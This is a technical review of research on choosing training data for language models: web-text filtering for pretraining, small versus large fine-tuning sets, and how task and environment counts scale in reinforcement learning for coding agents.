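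Leaked test questions probably do not explain the MMLU score of the model trained on DCLM-baseline, the filtered collection. When Li and colleagues removed passages that matched MMLU questions and retrained the model, its score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. They also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in choosing pages. Replacing a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and similar material raised the scores of models trained on weaker web collections by 1.4 to 2.2 points, but lowered the score of the model trained on DCLM-baseline by 1.2 points.

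At equal compute, a model trained on DCLM-baseline also scored much higher on MMLU than one trained on FineWeb-Edu (50.8% against 37.3%, with seven billion parameters and 280 billion tokens). A longer run of 2.6 trillion tokens, with code and mathematics added, reached 63.7%. This was close to the 66.2% of Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. The DCLM model was weaker at code and mathematics, which the filter had not targeted.

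Li and colleagues found that filters ranked in nearly the same order at small and large scales. Across ten methods, scores at 1.4 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.956 with scores at 6.9 billion. But the pool of raw text grew in proportion to the training run. DCLM-baseline keeps about 1.6% of the pool, which at every scale was enough text to complete the training run in roughly one pass. The test therefore shows that a good filter stays good when there is more text to filter, but it doesn't show what happens when compute grows and the pool stays the same size.

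A run of 15 trillion tokens would need about four passes over DCLM-baseline's 3.8 trillion. NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* describes a collection for runs of this length. It has four times as many unique tokens of real text as DCLM-baseline, plus 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens, and matches DCLM-baseline on MMLU. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on the collection for 15 trillion tokens scored 5 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, but only 0.5 points higher on average across ten tasks.

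### What a classifier selects

Many developers assume that a classifier finds web pages resembling its good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first published as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, show that this is only partly true. A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of reference documents and web pages gives each page this score:

score = r/(1 + r), where r = (frequency among reference documents)/(frequency on the web)

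A page's score depends on how rare its kind is on the web as well as how common it is in the reference set. If one kind of page makes up 2% of both the reference set and the web, its r is 1 and its score is 0.5. If another kind makes up 0.5% of the reference set but only 0.01% of the web, its r is 50 and its score is 0.98. A strict filter keeps the second kind and drops the first, even though the first is four times as common in the reference set.

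The team tested this with models of 350 million parameters. As the filter became stricter, accuracy on ARC's easier questions generally rose, but loss on the reference set usually fell and then rose. With two of the reference sets, models trained on strictly filtered pages predicted the reference documents worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

To find out why, the team divided one reference set into ten groups by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily improved predictions of the highest-scoring documents and made predictions of the lowest-scoring ones much worse. The classifier had in effect filtered its own reference set, and the documents it scored highest happened to be the most similar to the test questions.

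In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used a classifier to select a fifth of a web collection, treated that fifth as a new reference set, and trained a second classifier on it. A model trained on the 1% of text that the second classifier ranked highest scored 53.8%, against 50.1% for a model trained directly on the new reference set. They take this as evidence that filtering can beat training on high-quality text even when such text is plentiful. But their reference set was a loosely filtered part of the web, so the result may only show that a stricter filter beat a looser one.

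They also propose a test of whether a score measures quality in general. If clean text is truly better to learn from, a model trained on it should predict even dirty text at least as well as a model trained on dirty text:

L(trained on clean, tested on dirty) ≤ L(trained on dirty, tested on dirty)

This can happen because training is imperfect, and clean text may make common patterns easier to learn. Cleaner training sets mostly passed the test when the team created dirty text by shuffling the tokens in some documents, but sets ranked by the classifier did not. A page's score therefore seems to reflect its style and subject, which help on particular tests, more than a quality that helps everywhere.

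Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filters are useful mainly for removing bad pages, and they advise against searching for a tiny subset of the best ones. Their results only partly support that advice, because accuracy mostly kept rising as they selected fewer pages. However, they always had enough text to avoid repeating it.

### Common Crawl with no filter

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked which version of a web collection gives the lowest loss when compute is no obstacle. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the DataComp-LM pool and made five filtered versions of it:

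| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| No heavy repetition within a page | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English pages only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models with 15 million to one billion parameters on each version, for up to about 100 billion tokens, or around 150 passes over the unfiltered sample. Every run had its own learning-rate schedule, and they tuned weight decay to limit the damage from repetition. They measured loss on three other collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts.

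For the smallest model, most of the filtered versions did better than the unfiltered sample, and the results suggest that more training would not have changed this. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample did worse at first but overtook all five filtered versions as training continued, and this happened sooner in larger models. The billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered pages had the lowest loss, 3.37. Results on three sets of test questions were noisier but roughly similar.

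All three test collections are cleaner than the raw web, so familiarity with messy text does not explain the result. Even filtering for English gave worse results than no filtering, although the tests were in English. The larger models must have learned something useful from the discarded pages, or at least overfit less because of them.

These findings are compatible with those of Fang and colleagues, who found that training for ten passes over DCLM-baseline beat a single pass over RefinedWeb. Mohri and colleagues trained models on repeated passes over the filtered and unfiltered versions until the models stopped improving, then compared the limits they reached.

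But the scarcity of text gave the unfiltered sample a large advantage. A billion-parameter model trained on the DCLM-baseline version had about 70 parameters per unique token. No developer would train a model that way, and repeating the text stops helping long before such a model has learned to write. On this sample, the billion-parameter model needed only about one pass over the raw pages to beat the best result from any number of passes over the RefinedWeb version.

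Mohri and colleagues reply that a filter keeps the same small share of the web at any scale, so their comparison reflects the choice a developer faces. They also repeated the experiment with 100 million tokens of DCLM-baseline, about seven times the 14 million the filter had left and slightly more than in the RefinedWeb version. With enough model size and training, models trained on unfiltered or more loosely filtered pages still outperformed those trained on DCLM-baseline. The original result therefore can't be due only to the filter leaving 14 million tokens. However, the experiment did not test DCLM-baseline at a size where the filtered text alone would be enough to train a good model.

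### Shuffled pages and random strings

Deliberately bad text might still hurt even if raw web pages help. Mohri and colleagues added two kinds to their sample: random strings made from an invented vocabulary of 10,000 words, each three to eight letters long, and additional web pages with their words shuffled. In the most extreme case, they added eight times as much shuffled text as original text, leaving about a tenth of the data intact.

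The smallest model got worse with either kind. Larger models recovered almost completely from the random strings. With 330 million parameters, every shuffled mixture except the most extreme overtook the original sample after about 11 billion training tokens. The loss for the most extreme mixture was still falling when the experiment ended.

Shuffled pages still contain some useful information. They came from outside the original sample, and a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "Paris" near "France". The model therefore received new, though damaged, information when it had already gone through the intact pages many times. Random strings contain no such information, but a small amount of them also slightly improved one result. Mohri and colleagues suggest this may be because the noise limited overfitting.

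The shuffled text did some harm. At the start of a document, nothing indicates whether the words will be in order, so the model's predictions have to allow for both. When the team measured loss only on the first token, the model trained with shuffled pages no longer had an advantage.

Their explanation for the difference between small and large models is capacity. A large model may be able to process bad text with parameters that play little part in processing good text, while a small model has to use the same parameters for both. They illustrate this with a linear model that must learn several tasks at once. The rank of the model, r, limits how many independent patterns it can represent, and the lowest possible error is:

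error = noise + (sum of the squared strengths of every pattern after the strongest r)

With three patterns of strength 3, 2 and 1, a model of rank 1 has an extra error of 4 + 1 = 5. The extra error falls to 1 at rank 2 and to zero at rank 3 and above, where the model can learn the junk without learning the rest less well.

The calculation assumes unlimited data and inputs whose task can be identified perfectly. Random strings nearly meet the second assumption because a few letters are enough to recognise them, but a badly reasoned article in ordinary prose does not. The team built the theory after seeing the results, so it is plausible but still needs to be tested separately, for example by checking whether large models process junk with separate parameters.

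### From 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion

The whole pool holds 240 trillion tokens, about 360,000 times the small sample. To estimate when unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at that scale, Mohri and colleagues tested samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to seven billion parameters. They compared raw pages only with the RefinedWeb version, so their forecast does not cover DCLM-baseline, the stricter and better filter.

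With larger samples, models needed more passes before raw pages gave better results than filtered ones. The billion-parameter model needed about one pass over 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. With 80 million parameters, raw pages never gave better results on the largest sample. Larger models needed fewer passes, so the team fitted two lines relating pool size to the compute at which raw pages start to give better results. The team assumed 600 training tokens per parameter for one line and four passes over the pool for the other. On both lines, a pool of 240 trillion tokens requires about 10^30 operations.

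That is about 2,000 times their estimate of the compute in the largest current pretraining runs, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The agreement between the lines offers limited reassurance at this scale. By the 6ND rule, 10^30 operations means a model with 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes over the pool at 600 tokens per parameter, or about 170 trillion parameters with four passes. These are very different training runs, and both are far larger than any in the experiments.

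The lines fit the measurements closely, but each line has only one point per model size, and some points are estimates from runs that had not reached the crossing. On the largest sample, the billion-parameter model reached the crossing at about 6 × 10^20 operations. The forecast therefore extends the trend by a factor of more than a billion in compute.

There is also reason to expect the trend to change at larger scales, because extra text lowers the loss by less. As a rough estimate from the corrected scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, going from 87 million to 670 million fresh tokens lowers the data term in the loss by about 1.4, while the same proportional increase from 31 trillion to 240 trillion lowers it by about 0.013. Since the benefit of the extra pages is roughly a hundred times smaller at full scale, a lasting disadvantage of raw text that was too small to notice in the experiments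 could outweigh it. Larger models might also shrink that disadvantage, as the capacity explanation suggests, but nobody has measured how fast.

A random sample of 670 million tokens also contains few duplicates, while Hugging Face's experience with FineWeb suggests that most of the full archive duplicates other text in it. Mohri and colleagues do not expect this difference to change their general conclusion. They tested only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and left out later stages of training. They still expect filtering to matter whenever compute is the bottleneck, as it is for every model now being trained.

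### False content

Mohri and colleagues do not claim that all text is harmless. A model of any size will learn the wrong capital if it repeatedly reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France. Unlike junk, which differs from the text a model needs to predict, a false statement looks just like a true one but gives the wrong continuation.

To see how common such text is, they searched Common Crawl for pages with rare keywords from MMLU questions and used GPT-5 mini to judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported the answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The ratio of supporting to contradicting pages was higher in astronomy and college biology, and in world religions no page contradicted the answer. These subjects have specialised vocabulary, and few people have a reason to write falsehoods about them. The figures are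 weak evidence about topics such as diets, vaccines or elections.

A formula in the paper's appendix shows when a filter helps with facts:

improvement in loss = −log(p + (1 − p) × q)

Here p is the share of relevant training examples that give the right answer, and q is the share of wrong examples the filter keeps divided by the share of right ones it keeps. If half the examples are right and the filter keeps wrong ones half as often as right ones, the loss improves by 0.29. If 95% are already right, the same filter improves the loss by only 0.025. A strict filter that discards most of the correct pages on an obscure subject can have a q above 1, which makes the model worse.

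The classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-baseline score pages by subject, style and wording rather than factual accuracy, so they may keep a well-written false article and discard a clumsy but accurate forum post.

### Good pages in the middle tiers

Filtering by a single score can also discard pages that would be valuable for a particular purpose. *Unlocking Latent Value* (Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues, June 2026) reported how much Amazon had recovered from such pages. A combination of three classifiers sorted Amazon's web collection into 200 quality levels. Production runs mainly used level 200, so the team looked for good pages in levels 191 to 199 and 150 to 190.

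They labelled pages on 14 properties, including educational level, depth of reasoning and how quickly the content goes out of date. They checked each property separately and then in combinations, and chose a filter that kept pages with some educational content, at least intermediate reasoning and information that stays valid indefinitely. About 10% of the text in levels 191 to 199 passed the filter.

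The table shows how models trained on the filtered pages compared with a model trained on all of level 200, after 56.6 billion tokens each. The measure is loss on the correct answers, so a negative number is an improvement:

| Test | Filtered levels 191–199 | Filtered levels 150–190 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −13.7% | −12.3% |
| MBPP | −13.7% | −11.1% |
| Minerva-Math (mathematics) | −10.9% | +14% |
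| GSM8k | −2.5% | +18% |
| MMLU | +4% | – |

Permanence, or how long a page's content stays valid, was the most useful single property. News made up 89% of the most time-sensitive pages, and only 6% of those pages contained intermediate or advanced reasoning, compared with 32% of the pages that stay valid indefinitely. Removing news is a reasonable way to improve a model's mathematics, but the model would learn less about recent history. The strictest filters generally did worst on MMLU, which tests a wider range of knowledge.

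Varshney and colleagues compared filtered middle-tier pages with unfiltered top-tier pages. When they kept only the permanent pages in level 200, that level improved too. The results therefore show that the quality score missed properties that matter for code and reasoning, not that the middle tiers are better. The team chose its filter using the same five tests as in the final comparison, which probably inflates the result somewhat.

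### Selecting for variety

Another approach is to choose pages because they differ from those already chosen. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, a paper from September 2026, represent each document as a list of numbers that captures its meaning. They then calculate how much a new document would widen the range of the collection:

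leverage = sum over all directions of (document's extent in that direction)² / (how common the direction already is + a small constant)

A direction is a combination of these numbers that roughly corresponds to a theme. If one theme makes up 90% of the collection and another 10%, a document purely about the common theme has a leverage of about 1.1, and one purely about the rare theme has a leverage of 10. The method, which requires no examples of good writing, repeatedly adds the documents with the highest leverage and recalculates.

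The team trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens. They compared this method with the DataComp-LM classifier, each keeping 40% of the web pages, and with random selection. For code they measured bits per byte on correct solutions, where lower is better:

| Web pages selected by | Code, web text only | Code, with 30% source code added | General tests, web text only | General tests, with 30% source code added |
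|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 2.56 | 0.625 | 48.9% | 49.9% |
| Quality classifier | 2.67 | 0.637 | 50.2% | 51.5% |
| Random choice | 2.73 | 0.645 | 47.7% | 49.3% |

Selecting web text for variety worked better for code, and selecting it with a quality classifier worked better for general questions. Ma and colleagues conclude that the classifier removes too much of the web's code-related text, though it still beat random selection on code. Not all classifiers have this weakness, since FineWeb-Edu's made a model better at predicting code.

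Adding real source code had a much larger effect than any of these differences. It cut the code measure by about three-quarters and reduced the gap between the two selection methods from 4% to 2%. Selecting the source code for variety instead of at random gave a gain of about 4%. A developer who wants a model that can program therefore gains more from adding and selecting source code than from changing the web filter. Ma and colleagues got the best overall balance from quality-filtered web pages and source code selected for variety.

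### Learning how often to use each quality band

The Marin project, which develops language models in the open, combines several of these ideas in its data pipeline, Datakit. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, explains that Datakit does not apply one cut-off to all text. Held argues that some documents are worth repeating many times, while others are lower in quality but still useful, because a model will encounter messy text when people use it.

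Datakit started with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. Deduplication across all of them removed 2.13 trillion tokens, and a search for 13-word overlaps with benchmarks removed another 14 billion. The pipeline then sorted the remaining documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, giving 200 groups. The boundaries between bands differ for code, prose and mathematics, so a program can score highly without resembling prose.

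The team then trained just over 1,000 small models, each on a different mixture of the 200 groups, and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark scores from the mixture. Its predictions guide how often the final run samples each group. A low-quality band can still make up a substantial share of the final mixture if the small models did better with it. A topic that a general classifier would have discarded can also remain, because its pages are compared only with others on the same subject.

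The method has two weaknesses. The regression favours data that improves scores on the chosen benchmarks, so data for skills those benchmarks don't test can be left out. As in other trials of data mixtures, small runs may also give a wrong estimate of the effect of repetition.

When Held's account appeared in September, the team was training its largest model yet, Marin 535B-A23B, which has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each token. The *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) names Datakit as the project's system for choosing and mixing data. Pretraining finished on 5 November after 18 trillion tokens, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026), and the team changed its data mixture during the run. By the 6ND rule, counting only the parameters used for each token, pretraining took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, or about 1/400,000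 of the compute at which Mohri and colleagues expect unfiltered text to outperform filtered text.

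## Small and large training sets in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining data, and fine-tuning builds on that knowledge. If the model can solve a kind of problem but seldom works through the steps, a few hundred worked solutions may be enough to make it do so reliably. If it lacks the underlying skill, it will probably need many more. The right size for a fine-tuning set therefore depends on what the model learned earlier, which makes results from fine-tuning a poor guide to pretraining.

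### A thousand examples for a chat assistant

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, made the best-known case for small training sets. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 of the examples from forums and how-to sites and wrote 200 themselves. They kept the answers similar in style but varied the prompts.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. In 43% of cases, they judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a copy of LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples written by a language model.

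In smaller experiments with a seven-billion-parameter model, filtering 2,000 forum answers for quality and style raised the average helpfulness grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many filtered answers brought no visible gain. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to use, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis.

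Human preference is a weak test of that hypothesis, because people can prefer a well-presented wrong answer. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a particular task, such as school arithmetic. The task-specific copies got far more answers right. Yet when GPT-4o judged the arithmetic answers by LIMA's method, it preferred the copy trained on LIMA's examples, despite that copy's many errors. A thousand general examples can teach a model a style, but they are much less effective than task-specific examples at teaching a skill it has not mastered.

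### Eight hundred mathematics problems

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, extended the argument to hard reasoning. From tens of millions of mathematics problems, they kept 817 that strong models often failed, and paired each with a long solution that checks its own steps. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set and on two much larger ones. AIME is an American competition for strong school students, and MATH500 is a sample of easier competition problems:

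| Fine-tuning data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.5% | 79.4% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% | 32.3% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% | 58.3% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% | 72.8% |

NuminaMath's solutions lack the long self-checking found in LIMO's, so comparing the two sets is weak evidence about the effect of the number of examples. OpenThoughts is a closer comparison because the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote its solutions and some of LIMO's. But fine-tuning on OpenThoughts lowered the model's score on elementary mathematics from 56.7% to 39.0%, which suggests a problem with the training or the answer format.

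*Input-Time Scaling* (2025) found the opposite ranking with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The paper labels LIMO high quality and OpenThoughts low quality, but the model averaged 68.8% on four tests when trained on OpenThoughts and 61.6% when trained on LIMO. LIMO's advantage over OpenThoughts therefore seems to depend on how the model is trained and tested.

The evidence that LIMO relied on earlier training is stronger. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B on the same 817 examples, and it scored only 10.0% on AIME. The model used for LIMO was the same size but newer, and it was pretrained on better mathematics and code. The choice of problems also mattered. Training on 500 past AIME problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1 led to a score of 51.5%, about 16 points higher than training on 500 easy problems with solutions from the same model.

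In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) included a control that LIMO lacked. They fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 problems chosen from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. The model solved 15 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 (50.0%), compared with 11 (36.7%) after training on 1,000 random problems and 16 (53.3%) after training on the whole pool. Careful selection almost matched the full pool with a small fraction of the compute, but there is no sign that the other 58,000 examples did harm.

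### Larger sets that kept helping

Other teams have kept improving reasoning models by adding examples. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a training set for reasoning, then used the best method to produce 1.2 million examples. Scores rose as the set grew. The resulting seven-billion-parameter model reached 53% on AIME 2025 and 51% on LiveCodeBench's programming problems.

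For code, Nvidia's *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected about 737,000 solutions, each with written reasoning, to 29,000 competition problems. Accuracy also improved here as the team added data, and a 32-billion-parameter model reached 61.8% on LiveCodeBench. Removing solutions that failed their tests made the results worse. The failed solutions were probably mostly for harder problems, so removing them made the set more correct but less varied.

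Nvidia's *OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) has 5 million examples of more ordinary programming tasks. Fine-tuning on it substantially improved Llama and Qwen models of several sizes. This shows that a very large set can work, but not that a smaller one would have failed. The same is true of the 5 million Python tasks on which Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their CodeAlchemy models.

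Differences between the base models explain part of the disagreement. LIMO and s1 started with a 32-billion-parameter model that already had a lot of mathematical knowledge, while the final OpenThoughts model had seven billion parameters and less knowledge for training to bring out. The tasks also differ in how many examples they require. Competitive programming requires many separate algorithms, and a thousand examples can't demonstrate them all. Answering in the tone of an assistant takes far fewer examples. In *LIMA*, adding 30 conversations to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45% to 76%.

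Small training sets also draw on larger ones, as phi-1's exercises did. Some of LIMO's solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason through extensive training.

### Choosing 10,000 coding examples from 92,000

*Efficient Code LLM Training via Distribution-Consistent and Diversity-Aware Data Selection* (Lyu, Huang and Xia, July 2025) is often cited for the claim that extra fine-tuning data can make a code model worse. Lyu, Huang and Xia combined three public datasets into 92,000 Python tasks with solutions. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-Base-6.7B on subsets of 5,000 to 25,000 examples and on the whole set.

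Their selection method looks only at the task descriptions. It converts each description into an embedding, places as many movable points among the embeddings as it has examples to choose, and adjusts the points to minimise this loss:

loss = −average of s(example, nearest point)/t + average of log(sum of e^(s(point, other point)/t))

Here s is similarity and t is a constant. The first term pulls the points towards the data, and the second pushes them apart. The method then keeps the example closest to each point. The resulting subset covers the same range of tasks as the full set with less duplication, but the method does not check whether the solutions are correct.

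| Fine-tuning data | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 72.0% |
| 10,000 random examples | 64.6% | 74.3% |
| 10,000 examples that are hard to learn | 63.4% | 62.4% |
| 10,000 examples chosen for coverage | 69.5% | 77.2% |
| All 92,000 examples | 67.1% | 74.9% |

The best subset beat the full set by four problems on HumanEval and nine on MBPP, both less than one standard error if we treat the results as independent. The evidence is stronger that 10,000 examples, however the team chose them, gave most of the benefit and the other 82,000 added little. Training on a random 10,000 raised the number of HumanEval problems solved from 78 to 106, and training on the full set raised it to 110.

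Lyu and colleagues report that performance peaked at 10,000 examples and that using more than 25,000 may add noise. But they tested no size between 25,000 and 92,000, so the evidence for a decline at large sizes comes from a single run.

The training settings also affected small and large runs differently. With batches of 512 and three passes over the data, a run on 10,000 examples has only about 59 steps. The learning rate was supposed to rise over the first 100 steps, so if the settings were the same for every run, the smaller runs ended before it reached its full value. The run on 92,000 examples had about 540 steps, most of them after that point. Part of any decline could therefore come from larger updates to the model rather than from poor examples.

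Selecting data can also make a model worse. Training on the examples that were hardest to learn lowered the MBPP score to almost ten points below the original model's. Difficult problems helped in *LIMO*, where strong models had supplied checked solutions, but in an ordinary instruction set, an example may be hard to learn because it is confusing or wrong.

### Combining methods of improving the data

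Kuang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation*, compared five ways to improve fine-tuning data in December 2025. They used four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and the training sets of three benchmarks. APPS and CodeContests contain competition problems. The scores are pass@1, averaged over the four models:

| Method | APPS | CodeContests | MBPP |
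|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 8.8% | 6.4% | 39.0% |
| Augmentation: adding altered copies of programs | 9.2% | 7.0% | 39.1% |
| Cleaning: removing faulty code | 9.7% | 7.0% | 41.1% |
| Refactoring: tidying the code automatically | 10.0% | 7.0% | 42.0% |
| Selection: keeping the most consistent fifth | 9.5% | 9.0% | 41.5% |
| Synthesis: new solutions from a stronger model | 14.2% | 11.1% | 43.7% |
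| Synthesis, then refactoring | 14.3% | 8.6% | 43.9% |
| Cleaning, then selection | 8.4% | 7.6% | 40.4% |

Synthesis, in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a new solution to each training problem, clearly worked best. The team used a new solution if one passed the tests within five attempts. The problems and the number of examples stayed the same, so this directly tests the effect of better answers at a fixed quantity. As with phi-1, the new solutions also transfer knowledge from a stronger model.

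Combining methods rarely helped the models solve more problems. The best pair, synthesis followed by refactoring, beat synthesis alone by only 0.15 points on APPS and MBPP and did worse than it on CodeContests. Synthesis with augmentation, cleaning or selection never beat synthesis alone on average. Cleaning followed by selection did worse than either method alone on APPS and MBPP, perhaps because the two filters together left too little variety in the data.

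Some pairs did improve the style of the code. Synthesis with refactoring led to the fewest faults in automatic style checks, and refactoring with selection made programs easier to maintain. A model can learn to write cleaner code without solving more problems, as Improta and colleagues had found with security faults.

The selection results may favor small training sets. On MBPP, fine-tuning on about 75 examples worked better than fine-tuning on all 374. But the baselines were models fine-tuned on the full original sets, not the models as their developers released them. All four models had already been through instruction training, and a smaller set may have disturbed them less. The team ran each experiment once, so small differences in the table may also be due to chance.

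### Learning from attempts

In reinforcement learning for code, developers supply tasks and tests instead of solutions. The model writes its own attempts, a program runs the tests, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with one another. In its simplest form, the weight on each attempt is:

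advantage = reward − average reward for that task

Suppose 8 of 32 attempts pass. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all the attempts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. With a success rate of p and n attempts, the chance of a useful mixture is:

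1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

If a model solves a task 10% of the time, 57% of groups of 8 attempts and 97% of groups of 32 will contain both successes and failures. At a success rate of 1%, the figures fall to 8% and 28%. Tasks are therefore most useful when they are neither too easy nor too hard for the model being trained.

Many tasks fail this condition. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) started with 1,008 tasks based on real software repositories and kept only the 183 with both successes and failures. The model's thousands of attempts at those tasks still produced 81,216 training records. Varied tasks with reliable tests are scarce in this kind of training, even though text is easy to produce.

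The supply of tasks has grown quickly. *SWE-MILE* (2026) traces this growth from SWE-Gym, which turned real bug reports into training tasks, to SWE-Universe, which has about a million tasks. SWE-Gym had 2,400 tasks from 11 repositories. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenSWE, a set of 45,320 tasks from 12,800 repositories that cost $891,000 to build.

Fu and colleagues then used OpenSWE for ordinary fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. They had another model attempt every task four times and kept the successful attempts at tasks it solved once or twice. This left about 13,000 examples from 9,000 environments. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on these examples solved 66.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports.

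The team describes steady gains from more data with no sign of levelling off, but plots them against training steps. At its batch size, one pass over 13,000 examples takes about 100 steps, and the curves extend past 500, so much of the improvement could come from repeated passes over the same examples. Adding a second collection of tasks is a better test of new data, and the results were mixed. The 72-billion-parameter model rose from 66.0% to 68.0%, while a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 62.4% to 61.4%.

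### Returns to more tasks

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, measured the effect of adding tasks in reinforcement learning. Their pipeline at Xiaomi removes a working feature from an open-source project and asks the model to rebuild it. Tests then compare the result's behaviour with that of the original code. The team kept 5,545 tasks after rejecting those with unreliable tests, those whose solution could be found elsewhere in the files, and those that a strong model always solved or always failed.

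They trained the model MiMo-V2.5 on the full set, on random subsets, and on about 8,000 tasks that had not been through the filters. DeepSWE is an outside benchmark of software repairs, and the validation set has 200 tasks from the same pipeline:

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | Validation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| 1,000 filtered | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 filtered | 19.1% | 43.2% |
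| 5,545 filtered | 21.7% | 44.7% |
| 8,000 unfiltered | 17.1% | 40.2% |

The first 1,000 tasks produced about 65% of the full set's gain on both evaluations. Training on 1,000 filtered tasks worked slightly better than training on 8,000 unfiltered ones. A task is low-quality here if its tests reward wrong programs or reject correct ones, or if it is impossible, which wastes every attempt.

The gain from 3,000 to 5,545 tasks is harder to interpret. The training settings list a batch size of 32, and the longest runs shown have 70 steps. If each step used 32 tasks, the model attempted at most 2,240, fewer than either set contains. Both runs would then have used the same number of different tasks from the same source, and the gap in their results would be due to chance.

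He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, separated the kinds of data more carefully in October. They varied the number of environments, tasks and attempts one at a time and fitted a scaling law to −log(success rate), with a separate term for each. An environment is the setting in which the model works, including its tools, files and tests. These are the exponents for software engineering with an eight-billion-parameter model:

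| What the developer adds | Exponent | Increase that halves the term |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.39 | 6 times |
| Tasks | 0.24 | 18 times |
| Attempts per task | 0.10 | about 1,000 times |

The last figure is an extrapolation, because the experiments covered only a 32-fold range, but the order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, method and subject tested. Extra attempts at the same tasks, like extra passes over the same text, lose value much faster than new material does.

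Most of the benefit of new environments came from new repositories. With 64 environments, success on unfamiliar repositories was 18.0% when all 64 were variants of one repository and 26.1% when they were spread over eight. Adding tasks to a small set of environments brought almost no gain.

He and colleagues estimate that adding new repositories or other new settings is the best use of money until each costs about $40. OpenSWE's construction cost works out to about $70 per repository, although the two projects counted costs differently. At that price, writing more tasks for existing repositories may be better value.

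Training on a small set of expert-written tasks can also improve a model's results well beyond those tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code improved significantly on six outside benchmarks after reinforcement learning on 1,700 such tasks. One of the benchmarks involves software projects that take hours to build. The model also improved on benchmarks released after the team had collected its tasks, so leaked problems probably don't explain the gains.

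### The reach of the base model

Since the model learns from its own successes, reinforcement learning might only make it more reliable at things it could already do. Pass@1 can't show whether training does more than that. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 2% to 50%, pass@1 improves, but the original model already had a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

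In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with models trained by reinforcement learning, allowing many attempts at problems in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. These results suggest that training concentrated the models on solutions they could already find and somewhat reduced the variety of their answers.

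Nvidia's *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found an exception. After more than 2,000 steps of training on varied tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved some problems that it had failed on every attempt before this training. Short training on a narrow set of tasks may mostly sharpen existing abilities, while longer training on varied tasks can build on early successes to reach new solutions. The software results fit either account, because scores such as CodeMidas's 21.7% on DeepSWE don't show what the untrained model could have done with hundreds of attempts. Either way, better reliability is useful to someone who needs working code on the first try.

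### Data that changes during training

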